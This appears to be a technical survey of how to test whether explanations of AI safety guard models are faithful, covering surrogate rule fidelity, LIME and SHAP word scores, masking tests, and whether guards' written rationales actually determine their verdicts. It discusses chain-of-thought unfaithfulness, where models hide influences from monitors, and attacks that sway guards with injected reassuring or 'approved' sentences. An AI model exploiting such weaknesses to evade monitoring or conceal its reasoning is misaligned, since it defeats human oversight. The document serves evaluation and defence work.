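When an operator wants to keep an opaque guard model, engineers can fit a surrogate to it. They collect a sample of prompts, run the guard on them and record its verdicts. They then train a small decision tree or rule list to predict those verdicts, which may differ from the correct ones. Finally they compare the two models on prompts that they held back from training. The usual fidelity score is the rate of agreement:

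fidelity = number of prompts on which both give the same verdict / number of prompts

*Fairwashing* (2019) credits this measure to Craven and Shavlik (1996) and warns that someone can choose a surrogate that agrees closely with an unfair model but makes it look fair.

Gajcin and colleagues fit surrogates whose rules use concepts instead of single words. For each prompt, a language model generates reasons for and against the guard's verdict. A word-scoring method called LIME picks out the words that mattered most, and another language model discards any reason that those words do not support. In one example, the guard wrongly labels a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking as harmful. The explanation attributes the verdict to "cutting off heads" and "distressing imagery", and lists the culinary context as a reason against it. The software then merges many such explanations into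 general rules. Language models help write and check these rules, so the readable surrogate itself has opaque parts.

### Why 99% agreement can mean nothing

Suppose a filter blocks 100 of 10,000 prompts. Surrogate A never blocks anything. Surrogate B reproduces 60 of the 100 blocks and also blocks 40 prompts that the filter allowed.

| | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 99.0% | 99.2% |
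| Share of the filter's blocks reproduced | 0% | 60% |
| Share of the surrogate's blocks that the filter also made | None made | 60% |
| Agreement on prompts the filter allowed | 100% | 99.6% |

Surrogate A explains nothing about why the filter blocks prompts, yet its overall score is only 0.2 points lower because the 9,900 allowed prompts far outnumber the 100 that a moderator or a blocked user would ask about. *DeforestVis* (2023) notes more generally that overall accuracy can be a poor measure of fidelity when one verdict is rare or when some errors are more serious than others.

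The problem also occurs with real guards. On BeaverTails, Gajcin and colleagues' concept rules and the word-based tree each agreed with Llama Guard on 73% of cases, but the rules had an F1 score of 0.70 and the tree 0.16. F1 combines the second and third rows of the table above. On XSTest, the tree had slightly higher agreement than the rules, 63% against 60%, but its F1 score was 0.08 against 0.66.

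F1 has the opposite weakness when nearly every prompt is harmful. If a guard blocks 98 of 100 prompts, a surrogate that blocks all 100 agrees on 98% and has an F1 score of 0.99. The word-based tree's 99% agreement with Llama Guard on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, is therefore weak evidence that it captured what the guard's decisions depend on. Developers should report agreement separately for blocked and allowed prompts. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of explanation metrics, describes this practice for unbalanced data. Developers should also collect enough blocked prompts, because with only 100, surrogate B's 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

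### Borderline prompts and unfamiliar ones

Even on blocked prompts, much of the agreement may come from easy cases. A surrogate that only recognises blatant requests for violence will match the guard on all of those, but appeals and reviews mostly concern borderline cases. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 prompts lie close to the filter's threshold, and all 80 of surrogate B's disagreements fall among them. Surrogate B then agrees with the filter on only 60% of the borderline prompts, though it agrees on 99.2% overall. Developers can measure borderline agreement by selecting prompts whose scores are near the threshold, or by using pairs like "kill a Python process" and "kill a person". They can also fit a separate surrogate around each case. *Explaining Predictions by Approximating the Local Decision Boundary* (2020) does this for image classifiers and finds these local explanations much more informative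 than a single global one.

A surrogate that agrees with a filter on familiar prompts may not agree with it on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models to match brackets and then simplified part of their internal calculations. One simplified version made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably. Another version did slightly better than the original on more deeply nested brackets. These were simplified networks, not rule lists, but a rule list fitted to past prompts could also make a filter look less or more accurate on new prompts than it is.

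Gajcin and colleagues' results include a likely example of a misleading surrogate. They took 100 texts from a moderation data set and had a language model add unrelated material before and after each one. Granite Guardian, an IBM guard model, lost 29 percentage points of accuracy, while the rules fitted to it gained 4. Gajcin and colleagues count this as robustness, which is desirable in a filter. But a surrogate should reproduce the guard's failures, and anyone using these rules to predict the guard would have missed a serious weakness.

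A fidelity report should include how often the surrogate agrees with the guard on the kinds of changed input the guard is likely to meet, such as paraphrases, other languages, encoded requests and new attacks. Developers should repeat the test whenever they update the guard. They should also test prompts that separate features which usually occur together. If most blocked prompts contain both "how do I" and a violent verb, a surrogate may use the phrase while the guard responds to the verb. Prompts that contain only one of the two can expose this difference, which agreement on ordinary traffic would not reveal.

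## Highlighted words and the tests of their fidelity

LIME, which Gajcin and colleagues used, scores words after the filter's verdict by fitting a surrogate model for a single prompt. SHAP, another popular method, also scores words after the verdict, while Islam and Surdeanu's guard model marks words itself. All three can highlight the same word, such as "kill", in red, so a moderator cannot judge their fidelity from the highlighting alone. The usual test is to remove the highlighted words and run the filter again.

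### Scoring words after the verdict

LIME needs no access to a filter's internals. Islam and Surdeanu ran it on a guard model to compare it with their own method. The software makes 1,500 copies of the prompt, each with some words removed at random, and records the probability the guard assigns to each copy being unsafe. It then fits a linear model that predicts these probabilities from which of the 25 most informative words are present. Copies that resemble the original prompt count for more in the fit. The weights in the linear model are the word scores. If the guard rates copies of the stalled-process question as probably unsafe with "kill" and probably safe without it, "kill" gets a large positive weight.

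A linear model with one weight per word cannot represent the fact that "process" matters only when "kill" is also there. SHAP handles such combinations by averaging the change that each word would make if the words were added to an empty prompt one at a time, in every possible order. Suppose only two words in the question matter, and a filter blocks any prompt that scores above 0.50 (all scores are invented).

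| Words present | Unsafe score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| "kill" | 0.90 |
| "process" | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Adding "kill" first raises the score by 0.85, and adding it after "process" raises it by 0.55, so its SHAP score is the average, 0.70. Adding "process" first changes nothing, and adding it after "kill" lowers the score by 0.30, so its SHAP score is −0.15. A developer could learn from this that the technical word counted in the question's favour, but not by enough. The words of a 20-word prompt can be added in more than two quintillion orders, so the software estimates the averages from a limited number of masked versions.

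An explanation based on averages can mislead a reader who wants to know what to change. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example from lending, where American creditors must give rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The averaging method that SHAP uses gives each half of the combination 2 points, so a letter with room for two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. Correcting either half of the combination would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either of the reasons in the letter. Similarly, a blocked user might reword the two highest-scoring words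 when changing a third would have helped more.

Both methods query the filter with mutilated text, which a dishonest developer could exploit by making the filter behave differently on such text.

### A guard that learns to mark words

Islam and Surdeanu's own guard is called LEG, for "lightweight explainable guardrail". An encoder, the part of the model that reads the prompt, turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers that also reflects its context. A small classifier labels each list safe or unsafe, which produces the highlights. Another small classifier takes a weighted average of all the lists and gives the verdict on the prompt. Developers train the encoder and both classifiers together. The largest version takes about 15 milliseconds per prompt on a data-centre chip and produces the highlights and verdict in a single run, whereas LIME needed 1,500 runs.

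Islam and Surdeanu expect the shared encoder to keep the highlights consistent with the verdict, but the two classifiers can use different parts of the information it gives them both. LEG does not compute its verdict from the word labels, so it could highlight "kill" when the verdict depended mostly on "how do I".

To train the word classifier, Islam and Surdeanu needed prompts with the unsafe words already marked, but existing datasets had only a verdict for each prompt. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, to mark the words. Because language models tend to accept the premise of a question, Islam and Surdeanu asked it both why each prompt is considered safe and why it is considered unsafe, each time requesting the words responsible. If GPT-4o-mini accepted the true premise and rejected the false one, they kept the words that appeared in both answers. Otherwise the prompt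 got no word labels, and LEG learned only its verdict.

For a prompt about hacking into an account and stealing personal data, one answer listed "hack into" and "steal personal data", and the other listed "hack", "steal personal data" and "account". The final labels were "hack" and "steal personal data". The procedure produced labels for about two thirds of the prompts in two of the datasets and 86% in the third. The prompts without labels are probably the more ambiguous ones, because a leading question is most likely to succeed on those.

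One human expert then marked 50 prompts from each of the three test sets. Agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.44 and 0.55 (this measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). Most disagreements were about how much to mark, such as "kill" or "kill someone".

### Agreement with labels

On AEGIS2.0, a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, the large version of LEG had an F1 score of 79.60 for finding the words labelled unsafe, compared with 45.94 for SHAP and 31.74 for LIME. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that methods applied after the fact are less effective and that explanations from their own LEG are stronger and more reliable.

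The comparison does not support a conclusion about fidelity. LEG was trained on labels from the same procedure that produced the test labels, whereas LIME and SHAP used labels only to set the score above which a word counts as unsafe. LIME and SHAP were also applied to a different guard, one trained to give verdicts without highlights. Most importantly, the labels record which words GPT-4o-mini marked as making a prompt unsafe, and GPT-4o-mini was given no information about how either guard reached its verdicts. If a guard blocked the stalled-process question because of the words "how do I", an explanation with perfect fidelity would highlight those words and score zero against a label that marks "kill".

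LEG's highlights agree fairly well with a human expert's judgement, which is evidence of their plausibility. Measured against the expert's marks on AEGIS2.0, the large version of LEG scored 66.11, while GPT-4o-mini scored 53.28 when asked directly to find the unsafe words.

### Removing the highlighted words

Tests of fidelity have to involve the filter itself. Two common measures, which Jay DeYoung and colleagues introduced in 2020, compare the filter's unsafe score on the full prompt with its score on an edited one:

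comprehensiveness = score of the full prompt − score without the highlighted words

sufficiency = score of the full prompt − score with only the highlighted words

High comprehensiveness is good, because it means that the verdict depended on the highlighted words. For sufficiency a low figure is good, because it means that those words are enough to produce nearly the same score. In an invented case, a filter gives these results:

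| Text given to the filter | Unsafe score | Fall from full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 0.92 | |
| Highlighted words removed | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Only highlighted words kept | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| Same number of random words removed | 0.70 | 0.22 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.61 and sufficiency 0.04, both good results. The last row is a control, since removing any words damages a sentence. Here, removing random words lowers the score by 0.22, so removing the highlighted words lowers it by 0.39 more. A tester should average over many random selections, because a single one may happen to include "kill".

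Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a filter gives 0.95 to any text containing both "pick" and "locks", or both "forge" and "passports", and 0.05 to everything else. It blocks the question "How do I pick locks and forge passports?" One explanation highlights "pick" and "locks". Those two words alone still score 0.95, so its sufficiency is perfect, but removing them doesn't lower the score because "forge" and "passports" remain. Another explanation highlights "pick" and "forge". Removing these lowers the score by 0.90, but so does keeping only these. The second explanation therefore does better on comprehensiveness and the first on sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between these two measures, and between each of them and a third.

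Both explanations are right about the filter. "Pick" and "locks" are enough to trigger a block, which a moderator may want to know when deciding whether the block was reasonable. Changing "pick" and "forge" would lift the block, which is more useful to someone rewriting the question.

### Masking tests on two guards

Islam and Surdeanu tested LEG by masking its most confident highlights and measuring its verdicts again. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* describes a similar test on Arbiter, a guard that writes arguments for and against a prompt, gives its verdict, and then lists the words or phrases that made the prompt unsafe. Arbiter learned to list these phrases from LEG's word labels. Its developers deleted the phrases and recorded the probability that Arbiter gave to "unsafe". WildGuardMix is another collection of safe and unsafe prompts. In each row below, the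 guard was trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Guard and dataset | Measure | Full prompt | One removed | Two removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG base, AEGIS2.0 | F1 of verdicts | 86.5 | 66.67 | 52.02 | 40.44 |
| LEG base, WildGuardMix | F1 of verdicts | 87.09 | 83.28 | 80.51 | 76.99 |
| Arbiter, AEGIS2.0 | Unsafe probability | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Arbiter, WildGuardMix | Unsafe probability | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

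Both papers conclude that the highlights are faithful, and the large falls on AEGIS2.0 do show that the verdicts change when these words are removed. But neither paper includes a control with random words or phrases, so it is unclear how much of the fall would have happened whichever words were removed. A guard may respond oddly to "How do I my neighbour?" simply because its training data contained few broken sentences. Shanklin and colleagues cite several earlier studies which found that removing words creates such unnatural inputs and can distort the results.

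Even with a random control, there would be a second problem, because masking a harmful word can also remove the harmful request. If "kill" is removed from "How do I kill my neighbour?", the text no longer contains a request for violence, and a good filter should let it through, whatever mechanism it uses. LEG's F1 score counts this correct change as an error because it compares the new verdicts with the labels of the original prompts. Any accurate filter or human moderator would therefore score badly on prompts whose harmful words had been masked. Arbiter's developers avoid this scoring mistake by measuring the change in probability directly, but that probability would also fall if the guard had merely judged the edited text correctly.

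A stricter control would mask the words that a person, or GPT-4o-mini, considers harmful. If masking these words lowered LEG's score as much as masking LEG's own highlights did, the test would have shown only that harmful words matter to a safety filter. Testers could also use prompts that the guard blocked by mistake. The stalled-process question is harmless with or without "kill", so if removing the word reverses the verdict, the reason lies in the filter and not in a change in how harmful the text is. Arbiter's developers left out these more informative cases and tested only unsafe prompts that Arbiter had flagged correctly.

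The falls were smaller on WildGuardMix, where Arbiter still gave "unsafe" an average probability of 0.56 after every evidence phrase that matched the prompt was deleted. The phrases may have missed words on which the verdict depended, or the prompts may have contained plenty of other harmful material, as the question about locks and passports did. A sufficiency test would help to distinguish these explanations, but neither paper reports one. If Arbiter still blocked the prompts when given only the evidence phrases, the second explanation would be more likely.

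Arbiter also writes its list of evidence phrases after the verdict, so the list can't affect the verdict. The same words might appear in the earlier arguments, but the deletion test can't show whether they do or whether that affected the verdict.

### Checks that expose empty highlights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a simple test of whether highlights depend on the model. They replaced a trained image classifier's internal numbers with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned, and ran the explanation method again. Some popular methods still highlighted much the same parts of an image. These methods were responding to features of the picture, such as edges, and could not have been explaining what the classifier had learned.

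LEG's design suggests a version of this check for filters, in which an engineer could randomise only the classifier that gives the verdict. LEG's verdicts would become arbitrary, but its highlights would stay the same, because a separate classifier produces them. LIME and SHAP compute their scores from the verdicts, so their highlights would normally change. LEG's masking test would catch this fault, since masking "kill" would no longer have a consistent effect on the verdict.

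Testers can also plant a cause and check whether the explanation identifies it. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) added artificial shortcuts to the training data of text classifiers, so they knew which words should score highest. Some of the most popular configurations of explanation methods did poorly even on simple shortcuts, but one method that others had considered too simple worked remarkably well on BERT, a widely used language model.

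In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used more natural shortcuts. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, with one actor's name appearing only in positive reviews and another's only in negative ones. The names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews. On positive reviews, GPT-2 was right 84% of the time with the original name and 54% with the name it had learned to associate with negative reviews. Testing whether the model used the names matters because an explanation should highlight a planted word only if the model uses it.

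The experiment then compared the scores that explanation methods gave to the planted name and to a random name in the same review. LIME separated the two better than Integrated Gradients, which measures how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes gradually from a blank to the real text. A new method based on the model's internal workings did about as well as LIME on one measure and separated the names by a wider margin on another.

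Developers could do the same with a filter. They might train a copy on data in which "lantern" appears in a few hundred prompts, all labelled unsafe, and confirm that the copy blocks harmless questions about lanterns. A faithful explanation should then highlight "lantern". LIME and SHAP would have a fair chance of finding it, because removing the word would change the verdict. LEG would probably miss it, because its word classifier learns from GPT-4o-mini's labels, and GPT-4o-mini is unlikely to mark "lantern" as unsafe. The methods that did worst on the AEGIS2.0 word labels might therefore do best on this test. Neither Islam and Surdeanu nor Arbiter's developers ran it.

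A planted word is still easier to find than most real faults. According to Eshuijs and colleagues, Bastings and colleagues found that each method's success varied with the type of shortcut and its settings. A method that finds the planted word "lantern" might miss a filter's tendency to block questions written in poor English, because no single word causes that tendency.

### Whether fidelity tests agree

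Recent comparisons find that only some fidelity measures rank explanation methods alike. *DocXEval* (2026) compared such measures on models that answer questions about documents. Five measures produced strongly correlated rankings, including sufficiency and a score that averages the drops after successive removals. A sixth correlated moderately with these five, and two didn't correlate with any of the others. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) studied methods that identify which parts of a supplied text a language model used for its answer. Two measures ranked the methods in largely the same order, but a third ranked them differently.

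The two measures that agreed may share a bias, so their agreement does not necessarily show that they are right. Both tended to favour methods that leave out one part of the text at a time, and at least one of the measures also works by removing text.

Results also depend on how words are removed. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that rankings depend heavily on what replaces the removed parts of an input. LEG's testers masked words and Arbiter's deleted them, so their results would not be strictly comparable even if both had used the same score. The amount removed can also differ, since three of Arbiter's phrases can contain many more words than three of LEG's highlights. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removal tests may unfairly penalise some methods because different methods lose different amounts of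 information, and proposes a correction.

Other measures test the values of the word scores. One, called infidelity, treats the scores as predictions of how much the unsafe score will change when words are removed, and averages the squared errors, so lower is better. In the SHAP example, "kill" had a score of 0.70, but removing it from the full question lowers the unsafe score from 0.60 to 0.05, a fall of only 0.55. The error is 0.15, and its square is 0.0225. Another test checks whether the word scores add up to the difference in unsafe score between the full prompt and an empty one. SHAP's scores pass, since 0.70 and −0.15 add up to 0.55. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of word-scoring and similar methods, notes that methods designed to add up in this way pass that test trivially.

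Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the explanations rather than measurement errors. A red "kill" could mean that the filter would have allowed the prompt without the word, that the word alone would have been enough for a block, or that the word contributed a certain number of points. Each reading calls for a different test, and a general demand for fidelity does not determine which reading is correct. They propose choosing the reading based on the explanation's purpose and any rules that govern it. A filter's developer would then have to state what the colours mean before testing them, and the people who read the screen would need to know this too.

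## Written reasons from guard models

A reasoning guard writes reasons for its verdict, such as "The user wants to stop a program, so 'kill' is a technical term here". A moderator can check that claim against the prompt, whereas a highlighted word does not show how the filter interpreted it. But language models can write fluent reasons for either verdict on most prompts, so a sensible reason does not show that the guard used it to decide.

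### How guards learn to give reasons

A reasoning guard writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and computes each token from all the text before it. It writes the rationale before the verdict, so the rationale can influence the verdict. LEG's highlights have no such influence. However, the text before the verdict also includes the prompt, and the verdict could depend on the prompt alone.

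GuardReasoner, which Yue Liu and colleagues released in 2025, is a common point of comparison for later guards. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) describes its training on a public set of 127,465 examples, each with a reasoning trace and labels for whether the request was harmful, whether the model complied, and whether its response was harmful. The guard first learns to imitate the traces and labels, then learns to prefer reasoning that ends in the correct verdict. Developers who use OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard write the policy themselves, so they can change the rules without retraining the guard.

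Developers make two claims for these rationales, either of which could be true without the other. One is that reasoning step by step makes the verdicts more accurate. The other, which OpenAI makes for its guard, is that people can read the reasoning to see how the model reached its decision.

The training data gives a reason to doubt the second claim. According to *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, developers often give a larger "teacher" model the prompt and its correct label, and ask it to justify the label. For example, in *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) give their teacher, DeepSeek-R1, the safety policy, the text and the correct verdict, then train a smaller guard on the rationales it writes. Na says that GuardReasoner's traces were also annotated to support the correct verdict.

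The teacher model is given a label before it writes its explanation. Given the label "safe" for the question about the stalled process, it will write that the user wants to close a program, but given "unsafe" it might write that the user seeks instructions for killing. The smaller guard has no label when it meets a new prompt, so it may learn to guess the verdict and then write a reason to fit it. This is only a suspicion. Students learn to solve equations from worked solutions written by people who already knew the answer, and a guard might likewise learn to reason its way to a verdict from explanations written to fit a known label.

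Arbiter's developers tried to avoid one-sided justification. Their base model sees only the prompt and writes the best case for a harmless reading and, independently, the best case for a harmful one. It then writes a "deliberation" that compares the two cases, which the developers shuffle so that their order does not decide which one it favors. The developers train Arbiter on these texts.

The correct label returns during training, though. One part of the training objective penalises a deliberation that resembles the wrong case:

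penalty = −log [exp(s_correct) / (exp(s_safe) + exp(s_unsafe))]

Here s_safe and s_unsafe measure how similar the guard's internal representation of the deliberation is to its representation of each case, and s_correct is whichever of the two matches the label. For example, with invented similarities of 0.6 for the safe case and 0.4 for the unsafe one, the penalty is 0.60 when the label is "safe" and 0.80 when it is "unsafe". The label also determines the winner given in the text that Arbiter learns to imitate. If the original deliberation favoured the wrong side, the verdict in that training example contradicts the reasoning before it.

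### The same guard with and without reasons

Na tested the claim about accuracy by training the same language model twice on GuardReasoner's data. One version learned to write its reasoning before the verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. Both runs used the same optimiser and number of passes through the data. The scores below are F1 averaged over three tasks: spotting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

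| Base model | With reasoning | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | Not applicable | 82.90 |

Each score is a mean of three training runs, which varied by up to 0.4 points, so the difference of 0.07 for Llama is negligible. Na gives less weight to the large difference for T5. T5 may have done worse because it trained on clean text but had to continue from its own imperfect text when tested. LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters that writes no text, did slightly better than the released GuardReasoner models, which scored 82.05 with about a billion parameters and 82.50 with three billion. LeanGuard is also a newer kind of model, so its lead is only weak evidence about the effect of reasoning.

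Reasoning may help more on harder material. Na suggests that current test sets could be too easy to show a benefit, and expects reasoning to help with policies that have several steps or combine rules. Developers would write such policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, which this experiment did not include. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* also cites work by Makesh Sreedhar and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning can help guards learn from less data and generalise better.

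The result suggests that a guard does not need to reason to be accurate on these tests. It is weaker evidence about whether a guard that writes a rationale uses it, since a guard could rely on its rationale even if another version is equally accurate without one. Equal F1 scores also do not show that the two versions of Llama gave the same verdicts on the same prompts.

### What resampled rationales show

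*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) also reports a more direct test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can write several rationales for one prompt. Na had GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a reasoning guard that also reads images, write five new rationales per case and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on only 5.08% of inputs (2.5% for text and 7.8% for images). The length of a rationale had almost no correlation with whether the verdict was correct (−0.03).

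Na concludes that the reasoning mostly justifies a verdict the guard has already settled on. The formal argument compares the guard's verdict after reasoning with the verdict it would give without reasoning. If reasoning changes the verdict in at most a share ε of cases, it can correct mistakes in at most a share ε of cases. This follows from the definition, but resampling does not measure ε, because it compares verdicts given after different rationales and does not include a verdict given without one.

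A guard model can rely completely on its written rationale and still give the same verdict when the wording changes. One rationale might say "The user requests instructions for killing" and the next "This asks how to kill", but both contain the same misreading, so they would produce the same verdict. Similarly, a model that multiplies 17 by 24 in writing will get 408 on nearly every attempt, however it words the steps, but might get the answer wrong without them.

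The cases where resampling changed the verdict are more informative. If the guard interpreted the prompt differently each time its verdict changed, the rationale and the verdict at least vary together. But if it gave much the same argument for different verdicts, the argument did not determine the verdict. Testers could group the rationales by their claims and report the two patterns separately.

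Even at face value, 5% may not be small. A hypothetical guard that misjudged 15 prompts in 100 would make a third fewer errors if reasoning corrected five of them. The comparison on Llama suggests no such net gain, though new mistakes may have offset some corrections.

As further evidence, Na trained a probe to detect the guard's verdict from its activations at the moment the guard gives it, then applied the probe to earlier points in the rationale. The probe's average confidence that the content was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the rationale and at the end. We would expect this figure to change if the guard reached its verdict while writing the rationale.

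But a steady average can hide scores that rose on some prompts and fell on others. The probe may also have picked up how dangerous the prompt sounds, which the guard can register at once, rather than the guard's decision. Prompts like the one about the stalled process would help to separate the two. They sound violent but should get a "safe" verdict, so a probe that tracks the decision should score them differently from one that tracks alarming words.

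Other measurements have more than one possible explanation. Na found that GuardReasoner-VL gave nearly all its verdicts with complete confidence, with 99.8% of its scores at zero or one. This could happen if the guard's verdict was fixed early, but also if it copied the verdict from the last sentence of its rationale. When the same guard gave its verdict on a case with an image, only about 6% of its attention (the weight it places on each part of the preceding material) went to the image, compared with 47% if attention had been spread evenly. Na takes this as a sign that the reasoning makes little use of the image, but notes that attention alone does not prove it. The guard could instead have described the image in its rationale and then relied on that description, and the rationale would then matter a great deal to the verdict.

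The extreme scores are a practical problem whatever causes them. An operator who wants few false alarms normally raises the threshold for blocking, which works only if the scores separate doubtful cases from clear ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Na's LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful cases, whereas the text-only reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Such scores would also be little help to moderators who want to review the least certain verdicts first, leaving them only the wording of the rationale to go by.

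### Cutting and editing the rationale

To find out whether a guard's verdict depends on its rationale, testers have to change the rationale and keep the prompt the same. They can cut the rationale short or replace part of it, and then make the guard give a verdict.

| Change | If the verdict depends on the rationale | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the verdict after each sentence | The verdict may change when the decisive sentence appears | The verdict is the same from the start |
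| Reverse the decisive sentence | The verdict tends to reverse | The verdict stays the same |
| Insert a rationale for the opposite verdict | The verdict tends to follow it | The verdict stays the same |
| Reword the rationale without changing its meaning | The verdict stays the same | The verdict stays the same |

For the stalled process, a tester could replace "The user requests instructions for killing" with "The user wants to close a program". If the guard then allowed the question, its misreading had affected the original verdict. The reworded version is a control, because guards rarely see altered rationales in training and might respond to the unnatural text itself. Arbiter's layout would suit this test, since an engineer could delete the case for a harmless reading and check whether the verdict moves towards "unsafe".

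In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues ran tests like these on the chain of thought of general language models, which is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes, reworded it and replaced it with meaningless filler. The answers depended on the reasoning far more in some tasks than in others, and on most tasks larger models depended on it less. A result for mathematics therefore doesn't show how much safety verdicts depend on the reasoning. Na's two papers don't settle this either, because Na replaced whole rationales with others that the same guard had written, and those usually supported the same verdict.

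A guard's rationales could be accurate even if editing them left its verdicts unchanged. The guard might recognise immediately that "kill" in a question refers to a program, settle on "safe", and then write down that reason. Testers could check such a rationale against the guard's verdicts on similar questions. A guard that allowed the question for this reason should also allow "How do I kill a frozen browser tab?" and block "How do I kill my neighbour?"

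A guard's rationale may be incomplete even if its verdict follows every edit to that rationale. Suppose poor English in a prompt leads a guard to write "The user is being evasive about their purpose" and block the prompt. Reversing that sentence might reverse the verdict, but the rationale would still omit the poor English. Sensitivity to edits also creates a weakness, because an attacker might change the verdict by getting the guard to repeat a reassuring sentence from the prompt.

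### Influences that the rationale omits

Research on general models shows that their written reasons can omit what influenced their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and wrote plausible reasons that did not mention the pattern. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) ran a similar test on newer models that reason at length before answering. The researchers put hints to the answer in the questions, and when a model used a hint, its reasoning usually did not mention it.

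The problem persists in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports reduced monitorability for that model, which means its written reasoning is a less reliable guide to what it is doing. These findings concern general models answering questions or carrying out tasks. A guard model has a narrower job and was trained on rationales in a fixed style, so its omissions could be more or less frequent.

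Developers could apply the same method to a guard. They might add the sentence "The legal department has approved this request" to several hundred harmful prompts, find the prompts whose verdict changes to "safe", and count how many of the rationales for those verdicts mention the approval. They could do the same with spelling mistakes, a foreign language or a polite tone. If a guard's verdicts changed with the spelling but its rationales discussed only violence, a moderator could not detect the fault by reading the rationales.

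### Contradictions between rationale and verdict

Some failures are visible in the output because the rationale contradicts the verdict. Wang and colleagues describe under-enforcement, in which the guard identifies a harmful request in its rationale but answers "safe", and over-enforcement, in which the rationale supports a harmless reading but the verdict is "unsafe". They found both in a guard trained on unfiltered rationales. Both became less frequent when they filtered the training data, and even less frequent in the full version of their guard, ConsisGuard.

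They score each output on two criteria. Policy grounding is how well the rationale applies the written policy to the text, and decision entailment is how well the verdict follows from the rationale. A language model acts as the judge, and its instructions for the second criterion use a scale from 1 to 10, with 1 to 3 for a verdict that contradicts the rationale. A weighted average combines the two:

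consistency = λ × policy grounding + (1 − λ) × decision entailment

The blocked request about the stalled process shows why both criteria are necessary. A rationale that cites the policy's ban on help with violence leads to "unsafe", so its decision entailment is high. Its policy grounding should be low, because nobody asked for help with violence. But that low score depends on the judge reading the request correctly, and a judge that misread "kill" in the same way would approve the rationale on both criteria.

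Wang and colleagues first use the scores to discard poor rationales from the teacher. They then locate the guard's attention heads (components that carry information between parts of a text) that matter most for writing the rationale and for reaching the verdict. The two sets were partly different, so the rationale and the verdict could be inconsistent. Further training moves the activity of both sets, and the relation between them, towards the pattern found in examples with high consistency scores.

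The results for the larger guard, which has seven billion parameters, show how loosely consistency and accuracy are connected:

| Version | F1 on prompts | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.94 | 8.02 |
| Without the teacher's rationales | 75.90 | 9.13 |
| Without the internal adjustment | 81.10 | 9.11 |
| Full ConsisGuard | 81.58 | 9.39 |

The second and third versions have almost the same consistency, but their F1 scores differ by more than five points. In a separate comparison, an alternative training method called DPO scored higher than ConsisGuard on consistency (9.65 against 9.36) but lower on F1 (80.69 against 81.58). The consistency scores are also somewhat unstable. The untrained model scores 8.02 in one comparison and 8.39 in the other, though its F1 score is the same in both. Because the judge's scores helped to select the training data, a higher score after training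 may partly reflect a fit to this judge's scoring. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may be biased and call for more human validation.

Neither score measures fidelity, because the judge sees only the text, not how the guard reached its verdict. A guard that always chose its verdict first and then wrote a rationale to match would get full marks for decision entailment. The scores are more useful for flagging individual cases. Wang and colleagues found that outputs with lower consistency also had lower F1 scores, so an operator could send contradictory outputs to a moderator. Training that removed the contradictions by fitting the rationale to the verdict would remove this warning without correcting any verdicts.

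### Checking rationales against the source text

A rationale can also fail to identify what is harmful in the material. *TRACE* tests this on prompts, other models' responses, and the reasoning those models wrote before responding. Three large models labelled each text and copied out the passage that supported the label. The researchers kept a passage only if it appeared word for word in the source and came from a model whose label matched the majority. Human annotators handled texts with no qualifying passage.

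Only three of the guard families tested give explanations. The evidence score is an F1 score for the word overlap between the guard's evidence and the reference passages.

| Guard | F1 of verdicts on prompts | Evidence, prompts | Evidence, reasoning | Evidence, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.27 | 11.68 | 14.88 | 13.71 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 86.96 | 10.74 | 12.58 | 9.92 |
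| Octopus-14B | 82.59 | 9.53 | 14.56 | 13.25 |

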